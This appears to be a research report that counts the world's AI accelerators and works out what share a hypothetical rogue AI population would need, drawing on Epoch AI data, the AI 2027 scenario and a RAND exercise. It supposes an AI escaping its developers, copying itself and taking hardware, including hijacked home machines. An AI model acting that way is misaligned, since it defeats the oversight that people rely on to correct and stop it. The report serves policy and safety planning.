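# The world's stock of AI accelerators and the share a rogue AI population would need

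## The question and the terms it uses

AI accelerators are processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks, which underlie ChatGPT, Claude and most other current AI systems. The main families are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (descendants of graphics chips), Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres, where the largest AI models run, rather than on users' phones or laptops. The total number of these chips in the world limits how much AI can run at one time, whoever runs it.

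That limit bears on a question in the study of AI risk: if an AI system escaped its developers' control, got hold of computers and ran many copies of itself, what share of the world's AI hardware would those copies occupy? The rogue-replication version of *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario on the AI Alignment Forum (a discussion site for researchers), has about 100,000 such copies at large by November 2026 and about a million early in 2027. RAND, an American research organisation, used a similar story in a policy exercise. In the second turn, players learned that uncontrolled AI agents spreading through the world's digital infrastructure had carried out a cyberattack, and they had to advise the President on how to respond. Advisers in that position would want to know how much hardware the agents needed and how much existed.

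### Why large models need accelerators

A neural network is a web of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. A trained model is in practice a very long list of weights. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, have so many weights that their size alone makes them difficult to work with.

In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that keeps public data on AI computing, modelled Kimi K2.6. It was then the most capable open model (one whose weights anyone can download) on the institute's own index. Its trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes when stored at four bits each. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the hardware has to read the weights from memory again at every step.

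Epoch AI's calculation used a rack of 72 connected Nvidia accelerators, which together have 13.4 terabytes of fast memory and can move 576 terabytes of data a second. The rack can read 500 gigabytes in less than a thousandth of a second. Few desktop computers could hold the weights. One that could, and that moved 100 gigabytes a second (an assumed round figure for a good machine), would take five seconds to read the same amount, nearly six thousand times as long.

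That comparison slightly understates what a desktop can do. Kimi K2.6 activates only some of its weights for each token, so a hobbyist's expensive workstation with a lot of memory can run a model of this type slowly for one person. The rack reads all the weights because its many users need different ones. But an AI agent would need to run much faster than the workstation to read long documents, write software and act on the results at a useful pace.

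Accelerators differ from ordinary processors in arithmetic as well as memory. An ordinary processor works quickly through a modest number of varied instructions, while an accelerator does a vast number of multiplications and additions in parallel, and these operations make up nearly all the work of a neural network. Accelerators are also expensive and use a lot of power. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that Nvidia's H100 came out in 2022 at about $34,000, and that a single AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, as much as a running microwave oven.

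### Training and inference

Accelerators are used for both training and inference. In training, a developer feeds a model huge amounts of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights when it makes mistakes. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first and most compute-intensive stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators. Inference means running the trained model to get output. The weights stay fixed, and each request uses a small share of the hardware for a short time.

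An escaped AI that only wanted more copies of itself would need accelerators for inference but not for training, because its weights already exist and can be copied like any other file. Training a more capable successor would be a far larger task and would require its own hardware, which the share calculated below does not include.

Many recent models write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and Bengio and colleagues note that this increases the computing power needed for inference. An agent that reasons at length therefore needs more hardware per task than a chatbot that replies at once, even if both run identical weights.

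### One unit for unlike chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. The number of chips is a poor measure of computing capacity, because an accelerator from 2025 may do several times the work of one from 2022. Analysts therefore convert chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would do the same work. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024.

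*AI Chip Sales*, a public database from Epoch AI, converts chips to H100-equivalents by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the H100's figure (1,979 trillion), then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so a data centre with 100,000 of each holds 200,000 accelerators and about 330,000 H100-equivalents.

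The "8-bit" refers to how precisely the chip stores each number. Neural networks tolerate low-precision numbers well, and Epoch AI chose eight bits because leading laboratories now widely use that format for both training and inference. The choice usually has little effect on comparisons between chips, because halving the precision roughly doubles the speed of most of them. The measure relies on manufacturers' specifications, and real performance can fall well short of them.

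### Weights, instances and copies

This report distinguishes between weights, instances and copies, which everyday talk about AI runs together. The weights are the model file. An instance is one set of those weights loaded onto enough accelerators to run it. A copy is one agent working on its own task, and many copies can share an instance.

The rack has about 186 gigabytes of memory per accelerator, so the weights of Kimi K2.6 alone would fill most of three accelerators' memory. Epoch AI's researchers assumed that the model ran across all 72. Serving a single user this way would be very wasteful, because the rack must read 500 gigabytes for each step whether it is serving one user or several hundred. Operators therefore process many requests together in a batch. In Epoch AI's simplified calculation, total output kept rising until about 870 users shared the rack, for requests of 8,000 tokens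 in and 1,000 out. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMAX AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO*, a report on a benchmark that compares real accelerators and their software, likewise explains that operators get the most out of each chip by serving many clients at once.

What each user adds is a private working memory, which holds the model's running record of that user's text. At 8,500 tokens this record takes about 265 megabytes on Epoch AI's figures. The weights are some 1,800 times larger, and everyone on the rack shares them. (The record grows with the length of the text, and for agents that carry long histories it becomes a serious cost.)

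Confusing instances with copies can make an estimate wrong by a factor of hundreds. The rogue-replication scenario gives its population in "instances", but it evidently means individual running agents, which are copies. If "instances" meant loaded racks, 100,000 of them would need 100,000 racks. Nvidia had sold about 48,000 racks of the two types in Epoch AI's calculation by the end of 2025, so the scenario would look physically impossible. But copies can share racks, so 100,000 agents would fit on a small fraction of those 48,000.

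### What makes an AI rogue

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues its own goals and that no person or organisation controls. Usage in the field is unsettled, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which reviewed literature on AI and other safety-critical industries, found no common, clear definition even of "loss of control", the usual umbrella term. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control either extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition to keep emergency planning focused on catastrophic cases.

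The extra condition is unhelpful for a question about hardware, because how hard it would be to regain control depends partly on how many accelerators the system needs and whether anyone could cut it off from them. A definition that settled this in advance would assume part of the answer.

The simpler definition still excludes several cases. A criminal gang that steals a model's weights and runs them for profit has a dangerous AI but not a rogue one, because the gang can give it orders and switch it off. A company's agent that misbehaves inside the company's data centre isn't rogue either, as long as staff can still shut it down. A harder case is an agent whose owner gave it a goal, released it and then lost the ability to stop it. It seems reasonable to call that agent rogue from the moment nobody can redirect it, wherever the goal came from.

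The definition does not require malice or a known purpose. The players in the RAND exercise did not know what the agents wanted, but they could still have asked how many accelerators the agents were using. The arithmetic would have been the same for the gang's stolen model.

### The share, and how well anyone knows its parts

The calculation itself is one line:

**share = (number of copies × footprint) ÷ stock**

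The footprint is the average number of H100-equivalents that one copy takes up. It can be less than one because copies can share an accelerator. The stock is the world's total supply of AI accelerators, also measured in H100-equivalents. The share is the number of copies times the footprint, divided by the stock. For example, using invented numbers, a million copies with a footprint of 0.5 would take up 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.5% of a stock of 20 million.

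The stock is the most precisely known of the three quantities. A handful of firms sell these expensive chips, and the sales show up in company accounts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total above 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, and most of Epoch's 90% confidence intervals for chip sales span a factor of about two. It is also somewhat unclear which chips to count, because a data centre may not switch on a chip until months after delivery.

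Whoever describes the scenario chooses the number of copies, because the event is hypothetical and nobody can measure it. The formula works with 10,000 copies as well as with ten million.

The footprint is the least well known of the three, although an engineer could in principle measure it because it depends on real models and real chips. One reason is that developers of closed frontier models keep the weights private, and Epoch AI's researchers acknowledge that little is known about how these models are designed or how far they differ from Kimi K2.6. Another is that the footprint changes with the work. Epoch AI estimates that the same set of Nvidia accelerators could produce about 20 billion tokens a second if each request carried 8,000 tokens of input, but only about 500 million if each carried 128,000. A copy that writes at a steady pace would thus need forty times as much hardware in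 the second case.

The number of accelerators needed per copy also depends on how the operator runs them. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models the trade-off between the cost of each token and the speed at which a single user receives them. Larger batches lower the cost but slow the output to each user. A rogue AI short of accelerators could accept slower copies and fit more of them on the same hardware, so the number of accelerators it needed would be partly its own choice.

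These uncertainties differ greatly in their effect on the result. If the estimated share is 1% and the true stock is up to one and a half times larger or smaller than estimated, the true share is between about 0.7% and 1.5%. If the estimate instead assumed the short inputs in Epoch AI's comparison but the copies process the long ones, the true share is 40%.

### Two readings of a small share

If the share is small, around 1%, one common conclusion is that denying compute (cutting a rogue AI off from accelerators or keeping it from getting any) is hopeless. A population that needs only one in every hundred H100-equivalents might get them from careless owners, under false names or in countries that do not cooperate. To deny it compute, governments would have to monitor nearly all the world's accelerators.

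The other conclusion, which is comforting, is that the rogue AI would be badly outnumbered. If rogue copies occupy 1% of the stock, people control the remaining 99%. If every copy needs the same number of accelerators, people could run 99 copies of their own for every rogue one, and use them to hunt for intrusions, repair software and monitor networks.

The pessimistic and optimistic conclusions start from the same fraction, but each needs a further assumption. The pessimistic one assumes that a rogue AI could reach and keep the accelerators it needs. The optimistic one assumes that the owners of the other 99% would use enough of them for defence in time, and that the AI running on them would stay under control.

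## Counting the accelerators that have been sold and switched on

The stock in the formula can mean either the sold stock or the operational stock. The sold stock is every AI accelerator that manufacturers have delivered since 2022, when the count begins, including those not yet switched on. The operational stock is only those already running in data centres. Only a running accelerator can host a copy of a model, so the operational stock is the better denominator. But nobody can observe it directly, so analysts count sales and then estimate how much of the hardware is running.

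A more obvious method would be to list the world's data centres and add up their chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) takes a similar approach, using public data to list over 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. It estimates that the list captures only 10 to 20% of existing capacity, based on a comparison with estimates of chip production and sales, which cover far more of the market.

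### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia accounts for about two-thirds of the sold stock, so its figures matter most. Epoch AI starts with the company's accounts, which divide data-centre revenue into compute (accelerators and the servers around them) and networking (the cables and switches that connect them). It counts only compute revenue, which made up $111.0 billion of the $131.4 billion Nvidia took in from data centres from February to October 2025. Using the total would overstate the number of chips by 18%. Compute revenue also includes a little software and cloud rental, so Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99% of it comes from hardware, which leaves about $108 billion.

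The next step is to split this money between chip models. Nvidia doesn't consistently publish sales by model, but its executives give many details when discussing results with investors. In the quarter that ended in April 2025, Blackwell, the generation that began shipping in late 2024, made up nearly 70% of data-centre compute revenue. The H20, a chip deliberately weakened for the Chinese market, brought in $4.6 billion, or about 13%. The remaining 17% or so must have come mainly from the H100 and H200, from the older Hopper generation. Blackwell comes in two main versions, the B200 and the newer B300, and the B300 had reached two-thirds of Blackwell sales by the quarter that ended in October.

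The price of each model is the least certain input. Most Blackwell chips leave the factory in racks of 72. SemiAnalysis, which researches the chip industry, estimated that a rack of B200s costs $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per accelerator. The bank HSBC estimated $2.6 million, or $36,000 each. These prices differ from the compute revenue per chip that the calculation needs, because part of a rack's price counts as networking revenue and some of the parts come from other suppliers. Epoch AI settled on compute revenue of $33,000 to $42,000 per B200 and $38,000 to $49,000 per B300, though it acknowledges that the B200 range is a "somewhat unprincipled widening" of a narrower one.

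The table covers the nine months. The price ranges are Epoch AI's. The revenue split is rounded and derived from Epoch AI's quarterly chip counts and mid-range prices, and the other columns are calculated from these figures. H100e stands for H100-equivalents.

| Chip | Revenue | Price per chip | Chips at the mid-range price | H100e per chip | H100e at the mid-range price | H100e from highest to lowest price |
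|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | $47.5bn | $33,000–42,000 | 1.28 million | 2.53 | 3.23 million | 2.86–3.64 million |
| B300 | $40.5bn | $38,000–49,000 | 0.94 million | 2.53 | 2.37 million | 2.09–2.69 million |
| H100 and H200 | $15bn | $22,000–30,000 | 0.58 million | 1 | 0.58 million | 0.50–0.68 million |
| H20 | $5bn | $10,000–13,000 | 0.44 million | 0.15 | 0.07 million | 0.06–0.08 million |
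| **Total** | **$108bn** | | **3.24 million** | | **6.25 million** | **5.5–7.1 million** |

Nvidia therefore sold roughly 6.2 million H100-equivalents in nine months, and the uncertainty about prices alone moves that figure by about 13% either way. This 13% is pessimistic because it assumes every price is at the same end of its range. Independent errors would partly cancel, but these errors may not be independent. For example, if Epoch AI has misjudged how much of a server's price ends up in compute revenue, all of its prices for Nvidia chips will be too high or too low together. Epoch AI's own quarterly counts for roughly the same months add up to 6.1 million.

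An error in the split between models changes the total less. Moving $5 billion from the H100 and H200 to the B200 removes about 195,000 Hopper chips and adds 134,000 B200s, each counted as two and a half H100s, so the total rises by only 2%. The H20 hardly affects the total because it supplied only about 1% of the computing power in these nine months, though it made up about 14% of the chips.

Epoch AI repeats the calculation for every quarter since early 2022 and adds up the results. Nvidia's financial year ends in January, so its quarters do not match calendar quarters. Epoch AI converts the sales to calendar quarters by spreading each Nvidia quarter's total evenly over the days in that quarter.

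### Nvidia's own count

Late in 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave shipment figures that can be used to test the revenue method. According to Epoch AI, he said Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million Blackwell chips up to October, excluding China. Each Blackwell accelerator contains two pieces of silicon, which Huang counted as separate chips, so the second figure means 3 million accelerators. The revenue method gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells over the same period.

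The two totals are close, at 7.0 million and 6.84 million accelerators, but the model's count of Blackwell chips is 15% below Huang's. Rounding does not explain the difference, because 2.54 million accelerators would contain about 5 million pieces of silicon, and a chief executive rounding a sales figure is more likely to round down.

Epoch AI suggests several explanations. The researchers may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell, although Nvidia's comments on the split were fairly specific. The Blackwell prices they assumed may be too high. They may also have undercounted cheaper Blackwell chips, such as the B100. Correcting that would raise the number of chips but lower their average power.

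Huang's revenue figure also conflicts with the model. He said the 4 million Hoppers brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 per chip. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion to Hoppers, which at $25,000 each would be 5 million chips, too many to round to 4 million. The researchers raised their Hopper price ranges for 2024 and 2025 partly because of Huang's statement, so the close match on Hopper is weaker evidence for the method than it looks, and the Blackwell comparison is the better test.

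Huang's figures come to about 11.6 million H100-equivalents and the model's to 10.7 million. If Huang is right and the missing chips are ordinary B200s and B300s, the model understates Nvidia's sales by about 8%. That is a small error for a calculation based on revenue and press reports of prices, and it is well within Epoch AI's stated uncertainty.

### Google, Amazon and the smaller makers

Google doesn't sell TPUs the way Nvidia sells GPUs, so there is no sales revenue to divide. But it pays the chip company Broadcom to turn its designs into finished chips, and Broadcom reports its revenue from AI chips, which was $12.2 billion in its 2024 financial year, including networking chips. Epoch AI takes the 65 to 70% that Broadcom attributes to custom accelerators, subtracts the $987 million that Meta reported spending with Broadcom, and estimates that Google spent $7 billion to $7.5 billion.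 The same method gives about $12 billion for 2025.

The price of a TPU is harder to find. Epoch AI estimates the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and assembly, then adds Broadcom's profit margin, which it puts at around 60%. A chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $2,000 at a 50% margin, $2,500 at 60% and about $2,860 at 65%, so the margin alone can change the estimated number of TPUs by about 40%. Epoch AI puts the price of the newest model, the TPUv7, at about $12,000, while one research firm had estimated $8,000. At the lower price, the same money would buy 50% more chips.

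Google also discloses little about which TPU versions it buys, and the estimates rely heavily on conversations with TPU experts and analysts. If Google had spent all of its $12 billion on the TPUv6e, at about $4,100 each, it would have bought 2.9 million chips, equivalent to 2.7 million H100s. The same money would have bought 1 million TPUv7s, equivalent to 2.3 million H100s. The choice between these two newest versions therefore changes the number of chips by a factor of three but the total computing power by only about 15%. Older versions provide much less computing power per dollar, so a larger share of them would lower the total considerably.

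Amazon designs its Trainium chips for its own data centres and doesn't sell them, so it reports no chip revenue. For its first edition in January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that there were 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based on satellite images of two large data centres, Amazon's statements about them and analysts' guesses about what share of all Trainium2 chips those sites held. On 5 February, Amazon disclosed that 1.4 million had "landed", and Epoch AI now uses that figure.

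That episode is the best available evidence of how far to trust the confidence intervals. For most chips, Epoch AI runs its calculation many times, drawing each uncertain input from its range, and reports the middle result and the interval that holds 90% of the results. The interval reflects only the uncertainty that the researchers thought to include. In a note in the January data, they were "relatively confident" that more than 2 million Trainium2s had shipped by the end of 2025, which was too high by at least 600,000. They had, however, named Trainium as their weakest estimate. A later model that used the same kind of evidence gave a range of 1.3 million to 2.7 million, and the true figure falls near the bottom of that range. The error was also small relative to the world total, because 1.1 million Trainium2s are equivalent to only about 0.7 million H100s.

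AMD, Nvidia's main rival in selling GPUs to other companies, reports revenue from AI chips and ordinary server processors as a single figure. Epoch AI relies on a few remarks by AMD, such as its statement that Instinct accelerators brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, and has to guess the AI chips' share of the combined revenue in most quarters. Its guess for the second quarter of 2025 is 25 to 40%. As with Nvidia, it then divides the AI chip revenue by estimated prices to get the number of chips.

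Huawei discloses less, so Epoch AI combines outside analysts' estimates for its Ascend chips. Epoch AI assumes about 800,000 chips for 2025. SemiAnalysis had projected about the same number, while the US Commerce Department said 200,000, possibly because it was counting only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. The annual report of Cambricon, a smaller Chinese maker, gives the number of chips it sold. After subtracting small chips for devices outside data centres, Epoch AI puts Cambricon's 2025 sales at about 110,000 chips, each with roughly a quarter of the computing power of an H100.

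### The sold total

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the stock of AI accelerators sold by the end of 2025 at around 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's earlier figure of more than 15 million was published on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The earlier figure is lower mostly because Epoch AI then had Nvidia's accounts only up to 26 October 2025 and Broadcom's only up to 2 November, so most of the fourth quarter was missing.

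The 20 million total can be reproduced by adding its parts. Epoch AI's January rows sum to 16.5 million through September 2025, or 15.9 million after the correction to Trainium2. Voronoi's chart *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, which uses the same unit, gives fourth-quarter shipments of 4.5 million. Adding these to the corrected figure gives about 20.4 million. The table breaks down the total by maker, using Amazon's own count for Trainium2, Epoch AI's annual estimates for the Chinese makers, and the quarterly rows plus the fourth-quarter figures for the others.

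| Maker | Sold by end of 2025, in H100e | Evidence for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | about 13.6 million | Reported revenue, many price reports, and Huang's statement as a check |
| Google (TPU) | about 3.8 million | Broadcom's revenue, modelled prices, expert opinion on the mix |
| AMD | about 1.2 million | A few revenue disclosures, with guesses between them |
| Amazon (Trainium, Inferentia) | about 1.1 million | Amazon's own count for Trainium2, little for older chips |
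| Huawei (Ascend) | about 0.7 million | Outside analysts, who disagree |
| Cambricon | under 0.1 million | Annual report |

Nvidia is so large that a 10% error in Epoch AI's figure for its sales would move the world total by nearly 1.4 million, about twice Huawei's entire stock. The smaller makers' figures could be badly wrong without changing the total much, but they matter a great deal to anyone who wants to know what is available in China.

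The 20 million figure is also for a single date, 31 December 2025, and the stock has grown quickly since. Epoch AI's overview page *AI chips*, which lists an update to its sales data on 24 November 2026, reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of that year. Those chips equalled 2 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of the total sold by the end of 2025.

Epoch AI's previous series counted only Nvidia's chips, at a time when the Hopper generation supplied 77% of their computing power. Its newer quarterly database puts Nvidia's sales at about 4.7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2024, out of about 6.9 million for all the makers it covers, so counting Nvidia alone left out nearly a third of the stock. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in early 2025 to support the scenario, started from a world total of 10 million. The database's total to March 2025 is 9.6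 million. The database has replaced both older estimates because it covers the other large makers and Epoch AI revises it when companies disclose more.

### What the count leaves out

Epoch AI does not subtract chips that have broken or been retired. AI accelerators probably last between three and six years, so some of those sold in 2022 may already be out of use. The effect on the total is limited because most of the chips were sold recently. The chips that Epoch AI counts for 2022 and 2023 come to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. If owners had scrapped all of them by the end of 2025, which is very unlikely, the sold stock would fall by 8%.

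Chips sold before 2022 matter even less, because they were fewer and weaker than those sold in 2022, and Epoch AI's incomplete figures for that year total under 300,000 H100-equivalents. Its data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin in 2024, so they also omit some of those companies' older chips.

A larger gap comes from makers that the database does not cover. Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips, but most were probably early versions with a small fraction of an H100's power. Microsoft says little about how many of its Maia chips it uses. Intel planned to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 accelerators in 2025, each about equal to an H100 on paper, but it later wrote off $361 million of Gaudi stock, so it probably fell short. The database also omits specialist firms such as Cerebras and Groq. Epoch AI judges that all these makers' chips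 together probably provide less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. Its researchers describe much of their work on these makers as limited and shallow, and they argue partly that they would have heard more about any company that had reached AMD's scale. If the missing share were the full 10%, the true total would be about 2.2 million higher.

Amazon's Trainium3 is missing too. It became generally available only in December 2025, and an early forecast by the bank Morgan Stanley put that year's production at about 180,000 chips.

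Of the chips Epoch AI leaves out of its count, gaming GPUs seem the most relevant to a rogue AI, because they sit in millions of homes and small offices where nobody monitors them closely. Epoch AI omits them because nearly 90% of Nvidia's recent revenue has come from data centres, and because gaming GPUs are poorly suited to large models. A gaming card can run a small model, and a network of hijacked gaming computers might be useful to an AI system for other purposes. But it would add little to the hardware that could run a frontier model at a useful speed, because of the memory and data movement limits described earlier.

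Adding the missing makers or using Huang's higher Blackwell count would raise the total, while subtracting retired accelerators would lower it. Each adjustment would change the total by 10% or less.

### A check by electricity

Power data offer another way to check the count, because chips need electricity and data-centre operators, grid companies and governments keep track of it. Multiplying the number of megawatts by the number of H100-equivalents each megawatt supports gives an estimate of the stock.

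Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, roughly the peak demand of New York State. The researchers multiplied each chip's maximum rated power by the number sold, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other losses. The chips alone would draw about 12 gigawatts, which is consistent with the "over 10 GW" that Epoch AI gave for the smaller January total. Dividing 20 million H100-equivalents by 30 gigawatts gives about 670 H100-equivalents per megawatt.

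Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, which runs on Trainium2 chips, has a similar ratio. Epoch AI lists it at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts, or about 640 H100-equivalents per megawatt.

This agreement doesn't confirm the 20 million, because Epoch AI calculated the 30 gigawatts from its chip counts. If it had counted twice as many chips, the power would also have doubled and the ratio would have stayed the same. The comparison with New Carlisle shows only that the allowance for power is realistic. Testing the count would require a measurement of the world's AI data-centre power that did not start from chip sales.

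A more independent check is possible for one company, OpenAI, because analysts can estimate its computing capacity in two ways without using the total number of chips sold. OpenAI disclosed that it was using 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling to convert this into 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. A separate calculation divides OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion by rental prices and gives 1.64 million. The two estimates differ by about 6%, which is good evidence that analysts can convert power into computing capacity when they roughly know which chips a fleet contains.

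The number of H100-equivalents per megawatt varies a great deal with the age of the chips. The A100, Nvidia's main AI chip before the H100, has about 0.32 of an H100's computing power, and its server draws about 810 watts per chip. An H100 server draws about 1,275 watts per chip. A B200 in a 72-chip rack draws about 1,830 watts but has the computing power of two and a half H100s. One megawatt therefore powers servers with about 390 H100-equivalents if they use A100s, 780 if they use H100s and 1,380 if they use B200s. These figures leave out cooling and other equipment, so they are higher than the ratios for whole sites. Applying the ratio from a new Blackwell data centre to all the world's AI electricity would overstate the stock, because much of that electricity still goes to older chips.

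### How much of the sold stock was running

A chip starts work some time after Nvidia books the sale. A server maker may have to build it into a machine, which the buyer then has to install, connect and test. In May 2025 CoreWeave, which rents out accelerators, reported about three months between delivery and earning money from the hardware. By late 2025 this had fallen to weeks. The full delay can be longer, because Nvidia may book a sale when it ships to a server maker, before the final customer has received anything.

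Epoch AI estimates how many chips are running by taking the total sold by an earlier date, which allows for the delay between sale and operation. In its work on AI companies, it treats delays of half a quarter to two quarters as plausible, with about one quarter as the middle value. With a one-quarter delay, the chips running at the end of 2025 would be those sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100-equivalents. A half-quarter delay would raise the estimate to about 18 million, and a two-quarter delay would lower it to about 12 million, the total sold by the end of June.

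These gaps are large only because sales are growing so fast. If sales were steady, a three-month delay would leave perhaps 5% of several years' deliveries not yet running. The AI stock roughly tripled in 2025, and at that pace the same delay leaves about a quarter of all chips ever sold not yet running. Because those chips are the newest and most efficient, the running stock is also a little older and less efficient on average than the sold stock.

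One weakness of the method is that it applies the same delay to every maker. Google and Amazon install their own chips in their own buildings and may be faster than a customer who buys through a server maker. Amazon's figure of 1.4 million Trainium2s may already describe chips in use, since the company said customers had taken all of that capacity. Subtracting a further quarter would then remove some chips twice. A careful survey of data-centre power could narrow the range. At 670 H100-equivalents per megawatt, running 16 million would take about 24 gigawatts and running 12 million about 18 gigawatts, a difference large enough to detect.

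The delay therefore matters more than any error in the sales count, because it can remove up to 40% of the stock, whereas the omissions and Nvidia's price ranges each change it by around 10%. The delay also raises the share that a rogue population would need. The hypothetical million copies that took up 2.5% of the 20 million accelerators sold would take up 3.1% if only 16 million were running, or 4.2% if only 12 million were.

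## When H100-equivalents mislead

The totals for sold and operational chips both convert each chip to H100-equivalents by its peak number of 8-bit operations per second. This works well for training, which keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy most of the time. Epoch AI describes the conversion as most accurate for training and approximate for other uses, because chips also differ in memory and software.

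A rogue population would be doing inference, where a chip's arithmetic units often sit idle while the model's weights arrive from memory. Epoch AI reports that memory bandwidth, or how much data a chip can read from its memory each second, frequently limits inference. Memory capacity also matters because it determines how many chips an operator needs to hold the weights and the users' working data.

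An H100 can do about 590 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, and an H20 can do 74. On a task that needs 50 operations per byte, memory speed would limit both chips. The H20 would finish slightly sooner because its memory is faster, although it has less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed.

### Six chips on three measures

The table compares the six main Nvidia chips sold since 2022, with the H100 set to 1 on each measure. The unit counts come from Epoch AI and run to late October 2025. The A800 and H800, made for the Chinese market, are grouped with the A100 and H100.

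| Chip | Units sold | 8-bit operations | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 1.02 million | 0.32 | 1.00 (80 GB) | 0.60 (2.0 TB/s) |
| H100 | 3.12 million | 1.00 | 1.00 (80 GB) | 1.00 (3.35 TB/s) |
| H200 | 1.30 million | 1.00 | 1.76 (141 GB) | 1.43 (4.8 TB/s) |
| H20 | 1.50 million | 0.15 | 1.20 (96 GB) | 1.19 (4.0 TB/s) |
| B200 | 1.60 million | 2.53 | 2.33 (186 GB) | 2.39 (8.0 TB/s) |
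| B300 | 0.94 million | 2.53 | 3.47 (278 GB) | 2.39 (8.0 TB/s) |

The memory figures are the manufacturer's ratings. The H100's come from Nvidia, and the H20's from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024). The B200 and B300 figures are for racks of 72. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer who publishes notes on AI hardware, lists 20 terabytes of memory for a B300 rack. Both chips have slightly less memory in servers of eight, with 180 GB per B200 according to Nvidia's *DGX B200 Technical Specifications* (2026) and about 260 GB per B300 according to its *DGX B300 Technical Specifications* (2025).

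The split between the H100 and H200 is an estimate. Epoch AI cites evidence consistent with about 1.3 million H200s shipped, and applying its estimates of the H200's growing share to the quarterly sales gives 1.2 to 1.3 million.

The H20's rank changes the most from one measure to another. It comes last in operations per second, with less than half the A100's speed, but it beats the H100 on both memory capacity and bandwidth. Before mass production began, SemiAnalysis reported that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was over 20% faster than the H100 at running large language models. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the H20's speed advantage at 20%, almost exactly the same as its bandwidth advantage. The speed advantage would disappear on work that needs a lot of arithmetic, such as reading a long document before writing a short answer.

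The B200 and B300 tie on operations, but the B300 has about 50% more memory. Some chips from other makers also compare better with the H100 on memory than on operations. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Amazon's Trainium2 has about 66% of the H100's operations and a similar amount of memory. Cambricon's Siyuan 590 has 26% of the operations and the same 80 GB of memory. A count based on operations therefore understates how useful both chips are for holding a large model.

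### Nvidia's stock in memory terms

Multiplying each chip's units by its rating and adding up the results makes the Nvidia stock equivalent to 11.4 million H100s by operations, 13.4 million by bandwidth (18% more), and 15.2 million by memory capacity (a third more). The H20s supply 2% of the operations but 12% of the memory capacity. The H200s add about a million more H100-equivalents to the memory capacity total than to the operations total, and the B300s add nearly 0.9 million more.

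The footprint of a copy has to change units along with the stock. Suppose a million copies ran on 200,000 B200s. (This is an invented number, roughly matching the half an H100-equivalent per copy in the earlier example.) Their share of Nvidia's stock would be:

| Measure | 200,000 B200s, in H100e | Nvidia's stock, in H100e | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations | 0.51 million | 11.4 million | 4.4% |
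| Memory capacity | 0.47 million | 15.2 million | 3.1% |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.48 million | 13.4 million | 3.6% |

The share falls by about 30% when measured by memory capacity and 20% when measured by memory bandwidth. Most of the change comes from the larger stock, and the rest from the B200 being worth slightly fewer H100s in memory than in operations. A two-quarter delay between sale and operation has a larger effect than these corrections, in the opposite direction.

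The change would be much larger for a population running on H20s, and in the opposite direction. Half a million H20s are only 0.7% of Nvidia's stock by operations, but 3.9% by memory capacity and 4.4% by memory bandwidth. An analyst who looked only at operations could dismiss those chips as negligible, even though they have as much memory as 600,000 H100s.

Epoch AI estimates that the chips all makers have shipped since 2022 have a combined memory bandwidth of about 70 million terabytes a second, with a range of 68 to 75 million. An H100 has 3.35 terabytes a second, so this equals about 21 million H100s. That is about 5% more than the 20 million counted by operations, and a few weeks' difference between the two cut-off dates could explain the gap.

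The memory advantage may not last. According to Nvidia's preliminary figures for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, a server of eight chips has 3.8 times the 8-bit operations of a B300 server but only about 10% more memory. Each Rubin is therefore equivalent to about 8.6 H100s in operations and 3.6 in memory capacity. Adding roughly 760,000 Rubins to the stock in the table would make its H100-equivalent totals for operations and memory equal. Beyond that, counting operations would overstate the memory available and make the share a population needs look too small.

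### What the specifications leave out

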